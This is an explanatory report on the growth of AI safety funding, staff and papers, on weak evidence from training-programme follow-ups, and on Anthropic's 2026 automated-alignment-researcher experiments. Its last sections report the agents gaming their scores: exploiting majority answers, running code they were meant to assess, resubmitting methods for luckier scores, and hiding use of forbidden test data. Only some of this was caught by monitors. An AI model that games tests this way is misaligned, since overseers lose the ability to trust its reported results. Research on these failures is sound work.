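Funding for AI safety, the number of people working on it and the number of papers they publish have all grown many times over since 2019. The evidence that the money led to more papers is much weaker than it is for NIH grants, because evaluators have mostly tracked people who received money or training without comparing them to similar people who did not. Funders can now also pay for AI agents to do some of the research, as Anthropic did in two experiments in 2026.

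### Money, people and papers

| Year | Philanthropic funding | People working on AI safety (FTE) | Safety papers at three large conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $40 million | no figure | 9 |
| 2022 | no comparable figure | about 400 | 48 |
| 2023 | about $80 million | no figure | 101 |
| 2025 | about $566 million | about 1,100 | 744 |

The 2025 staff figure comes from a list of 68 active technical organisations, with about 620 full-time equivalents, and 45 organisations that work on policy, advocacy or forecasting, with 489. The list's compiler used one of Google's AI research tools to find organisations, then estimated each one's staff from its website. He had estimated 300 technical staff and 100 others for 2022, so his estimate doubled for technical staff and grew almost fivefold for the others. Part of the rise may be due to the 2025 list being longer.

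The list overcounts some groups and omits others. It includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. It also gives 25 people to a Cambridge centre where, according to someone who works there, perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant. But it leaves out researchers in ordinary university departments who work on safety without calling themselves AI safety researchers, and one academic in the area expects that omission to outweigh the overcounting.

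*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 by the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). Of the 55,794 papers, 2,328 were about safety. Their share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, when two of the conferences alone accepted 999 safety papers. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their safety work.

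Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition and gets much larger numbers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, and that the yearly number grew by 312 per cent. These articles were only about 2 per cent of all AI research, the same share as in ETO's earlier *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022 and found clusters of articles on subjects such as gender bias and data poisoning. Safety research has roughly kept pace with AI research by the broad definition, but has grown far faster by the narrow one.

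### Why growth in all three proves little

Funding and the number of conference papers both rose about sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that each extra dollar bought the same amount of research. From 2019 to 2023, funding only doubled while the number of papers rose elevenfold, and the 2025 funding figure covers more donors and more kinds of work than the earlier ones.

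Most of the new money also arrived too late, in 2025, to explain the jump from 101 to 370 papers in 2024. Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants seem to have been about $46 million in both 2023 and 2024, as far as the two figures are comparable.

A more likely cause of the jump is the arrival of capable chatbots, which drew researchers and donors to the subject at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to this interest, though the organisation thinks AI safety would have grown much less without active recruitment. Research can also attract funding. Coefficient Giving issued its 2025 call for proposals partly because better models had made safety experiments easier.

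Most of the new papers come from people outside the organisations that safety donors support. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* looked for links to a set of safety organisations and funders, and found them in five of the nine safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text was available. The number of linked papers therefore rose 30-fold, while the number of other papers rose about 200-fold. Across all years, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, far too few to change the pattern.

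The 150 linked papers are a poor measure of what funding added. Some might have appeared without it, and the count may miss papers that credit no funder but still benefited from funding, for example because the author learned the subject at a conference that a foundation paid for.

Growth by country also suggests that other factors contributed. Between 2019 and 2024 the yearly number of safety articles grew by 66 per cent in the United States, 365 per cent in China and 1,481 per cent in India, according to ETO's *AI safety*. Most of the large private donors are American, so their grants are unlikely to explain much of the growth in China or India. The comparison is rough, because ETO's figures change between releases. American organisations had authors on 30 per cent of the articles from 2018 to 2023 in one release, but on 21 per cent of those from 2019 to 2024 in a later one, and one year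 of new data can't explain so large a fall.

### Following people after training

More direct evidence comes from following individuals. MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for about three months, has surveyed its alumni and tracked their papers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, describes the funder's own surveys of people in the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, uses LinkedIn profiles to follow people from nine fellowships, including MATS. BlueDot Impact compared what people planned before its 2022 alignment course with what they did later.

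| Follow-up | Sample | Result | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey | 329 people in the field or likely to join it | 60% named a programme it funded among their top four career influences | None |
| MATS's 2024 survey | 72 alumni, 46% of the first four programmes | 78% worked on alignment and 68% had published on it | None |
| MATS's record of papers | 199 fellows from six later cohorts | 73% had at least one paper after the programme | None |
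| Clay's count | 647 people from nine fellowships | About 80% worked in AI safety | None |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 participants | Full-time AI safety workers rose from 18 to 123 | Participants' own earlier plans |

The survey results depend heavily on who answered. In one MATS survey, 72 of about 157 alumni (46 per cent) responded, and 56 of them worked on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. A 2025 MATS survey had 123 respondents, but MATS describes it as skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Clay judged by eye whether each person worked in AI safety and calls his 80 per cent a rough indication.

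Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about, and respondents knew that a major funder was running the survey. Bergal acknowledges both problems. The survey also sampled people already in the field or likely to join it, so it couldn't show how many took the same courses and then did something else.

Even accurate numbers would not show what the training changed. MATS admits people who already want to work on AI safety, and many would have found another way into the field. In a MATS survey, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, which combines a weak claim with a strong one. The most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. About 30 per cent said they would have taken part without any stipend, so the stipend did not determine whether they took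 part, although their mentoring and office space still needed funding.

BlueDot has the best of these comparisons. Of the 105 participants who had moved into full-time AI safety work since the course began, 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 already intended to join, and the course may have helped them do so sooner. Not counting those 85, the course added at most about 20 people out of 342, or 6 per cent, which may still be good value for a short course.

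80,000 Hours says that nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety jobs. It adds that if the courses made each of them 10 per cent more likely to join the field, the courses account for nearly 100 careers. The 10 per cent is an assumption, and the 1,000 is hard to reconcile with a field that had about 1,100 people in 2025. Either the field is much larger than the list of organisations suggests, or BlueDot counts more kinds of job as AI safety than the list does.

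### Where better evidence could come from

MATS could run a version of the NIH comparison with records it already holds. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, about 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers, with another 63 on a waiting list. Selection was imprecise in earlier cohorts. Information from applications explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings, and a coding test that helped people get in didn't predict those ratings at all. People on the waiting list are therefore probably similar to the weakest of those admitted, and following both groups for two years would give a reasonable estimate of what the programme adds.

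A study of how funding affects publications needs to wait about two years at minimum before counting papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that only 12 of 87 fellows had a paper about six months after their cohort finished. The UK's Alignment Project could compare its grantees with its 41 unsuccessful finalists, although advice from its staff improved the finalists' proposals too.

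The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants are old enough to judge by their long-run results. The conference count is no help here because it starts in 2019, when recipients had probably already spent most of the money. An evaluator would need the recipients' papers and career histories since the grants, and ideally the same information for applicants who narrowly missed getting one.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Future Fund grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. An evaluator could therefore compare grantees the fund had already paid with those still waiting, though replacement grants from Open Philanthropy would make any difference harder to detect. The fund did have some influence, as seven of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named it as one of their main career influences.

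### What limits the field

People who think money is the main limit can point to good work that funders turned away. The Alignment Project rejected 41 of the 101 proposals it had shortlisted. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote in late 2024 that more than two-thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort applied to it for money afterwards, many with competitive applications. Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, has written that many of the people it rejects are proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. All three organisations distribute or seek money for this work, so they have a reason to stress how much of it goes unfunded.

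Employers describe a shortage of experienced people instead. 80,000 Hours reports that some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but usually only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The field has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers. At the think tank IAPS, one round of a policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified candidates. Muehlhauser's account suggested that in 2026 the largest funder was shorter of staff to assess requests than of money.

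Both accounts can be true if the shortage is of people who can supervise others. Kidd describes mentors as scarce. In MATS's 2024 survey, 72 per cent of alumni called mentoring the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and the least useful mentors were generally those with little time or experience. An organisation with more money can hire experienced supervisors from other employers, but funding can't quickly increase the total number of them.

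Training programmes may be making the shortage of supervisors worse. About 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. If each trains for three months, about 500 will need supervision at any one time, close to one for every full-time technical researcher in the 2025 count. The field could also run short of money for salaries the following year. If half of the 2,000 found technical jobs at an illustrative cost of $200,000 a year each, they would add $200 million to the field's yearly costs, nearly as much as private funders probably gave to technical research in 2025.

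There is less agreement about whether the field lacks ideas. Coefficient Giving thinks it has more promising questions than people or money to pursue them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* recommends prioritizing more relevant and varied research over simply adding papers and researchers. Of the 2,328 papers it counts, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only nine were on control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its safeguards. Researchers publish much of their control work outside the conferences it covers, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

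Company researchers seem to contribute to more work than they lead, perhaps partly because outsiders need their experience and models. Google DeepMind's staff led 42 of the safety papers but appeared on 107. Access to company models matters because a method that works on small open models may fail on a commercial one, as one did in Anthropic's first experiment with automated researchers.

### Whether past funding produced anything useful

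A harsher objection is that funding has produced many papers but little that makes AI safer. Some of the people closest to the funding partly agree. From 2021, Bergal split her time equally between technical research grants and training grants, and she came to think the training grants did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She thinks technical grants are much more promising now. She isn't neutral, since she later moved to training full-time, but few people have worked on both kinds of grant.

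Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that his early theoretical work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was "kind of useless impact wise". But the year of internships that included this work persuaded him that he could have a career in AI safety. Judged by the number of papers he wrote that year, the funding would seem to have achieved little, but it may have helped bring in a researcher who has since worked on interpretability at two leading companies.

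Some popular lines of research have disappointed. In a 2025 report listed by Arb Research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described negative results for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts, and gave them lower priority. The money wasn't wasted, because the finding saves other people time. But it shows why the number of interpretability papers, 657, is a poor measure of how much safer anyone has become.

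Other critics think the field has done harm, for instance by drawing attention to AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. 80,000 Hours reports this view but does not share it. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. If that is right, research output is the wrong thing to measure, and a minimum budget commitment that pays only for research would not cover much of what the field does.

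Apollo Research is the most concrete case on the other side. Its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, began safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, joined MATS in early 2023, and started Apollo after concluding that nobody was testing whether models deceive their developers. He says the company "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Apollo has since tested Claude models for Anthropic, so a small personal grant and a few months of training helped create an outside tester that a leading company uses. Bergal picked this story because it was a success, so it can't show how many similar grants produced nothing useful.

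### Anthropic's first automated researchers

If AI agents can do alignment research, a funder may be able to pay for computing power instead of waiting for experienced people. Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in April 2026 as *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The research problem was how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people may one day have to do with AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model acted as the supervisor and a larger one as the student.

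Anthropic scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

recovered share = (student's result − supervisor's result) / (best possible student result − supervisor's result)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student could reach 80 per cent with perfect training, and the method brings it to 75 per cent, the recovered share is 0.75.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They recovered 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days and cost $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their week cost about $16,800, so the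 agents recovered about four times as much of the gap for a similar amount of money.

The results held up less well on other tasks and on a larger model. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, but the second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its commercial training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple score, so the failure may not be general. But the agents had tuned their methods to particular small models and data, and Anthropic learned how badly the methods carried over only by testing on a larger model.

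The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code worked, but ran them instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes the larger test. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs, leaks of private information and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

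For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor that checked for rule-breaking. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one high-end chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

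A method's score on each test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and 20 per cent on a third would score about 50 per cent overall, compared with an ordinary average of 60 per cent. One that made no progress on the third test would score zero overall.

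On all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests was important because when the agents optimised for only one, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20 per cent for the ideas of six researchers.

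The contest favoured the agents. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods, learn from the results and keep the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, so the best human idea there was easy to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. A fairer comparison would let the same researchers run experiments for two days.

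The difference in cost is still large. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person to spend eight hours on an idea. Neither figure includes the chips used to train the models or the time of the people who built the tests and the monitoring system. The $4 is also not comparable with April's $22, which included model training.

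Chen and colleagues then gave 30 new groups of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. All the agents had read the same published research, most of it presumably by people, so this doesn't show that agents could work without any human ideas.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored close to the released version on the ten behaviours. This result is more encouraging than April's failure on a commercial model, but it covers only behaviours the researchers had chosen to measure.

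### What compute can and cannot buy

A budget of $2 million would pay for about 110 experiments the size of Anthropic's first. For all of them to produce useful research, there would need to be that many problems with a trustworthy score. Anthropic chose its April problem because success was easy to measure, and warned that success on most alignment problems is harder to measure. It expects that checking results may replace thinking of ideas as the main limit on research.

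Checking the agents' work can cost more than running them. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 150 methods from one of the August runs, the reading would take 25 hours and cost $3,750, about four times the agents' fees. Chen and colleagues had AI monitors do most of the checking, and excluded the 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs in which they detected cheating. That figure leaves out any cheating the monitors missed. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and others had hidden their use of forbidden test data.

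*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest where no good test exists. For example, agents could produce a long, convincing argument that a new model has no hidden goals. If the argument contained a serious mistake that neither people nor other agents noticed, the developer would release the model believing it was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help. Running more copies of the same agent may not reveal the mistake, since they would probably miss the same mistakes. A failed search for a solution is safer because the developer at least knows the problem remains.

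Automated research may still let outside groups do more with modest budgets. Chen and colleagues published their code and used open models for most of their tests, so a university could repeat much of the work, except for the trial on an early version of Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic has.

Training programmes are already spending more on computing. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute over 12 weeks. For the autumn, it kept the stipend at about the same rate, $5,000 a month, but roughly doubled compute to $8,000 a month.

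Some people think funders should go further and spend less on beginners. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who expects AI to outdo top experts by about 2028, would already give lower priority to the earliest stages of training. Another replied that newcomers can use AI to fill gaps in their experience and don't need five years of research experience to contribute. The August results partly support both views. Agents can already do much of the trial and error that a new researcher might have learned from, but people still had to choose the ten behaviours, decide which tests measured them and look for what the scores didn't capture.
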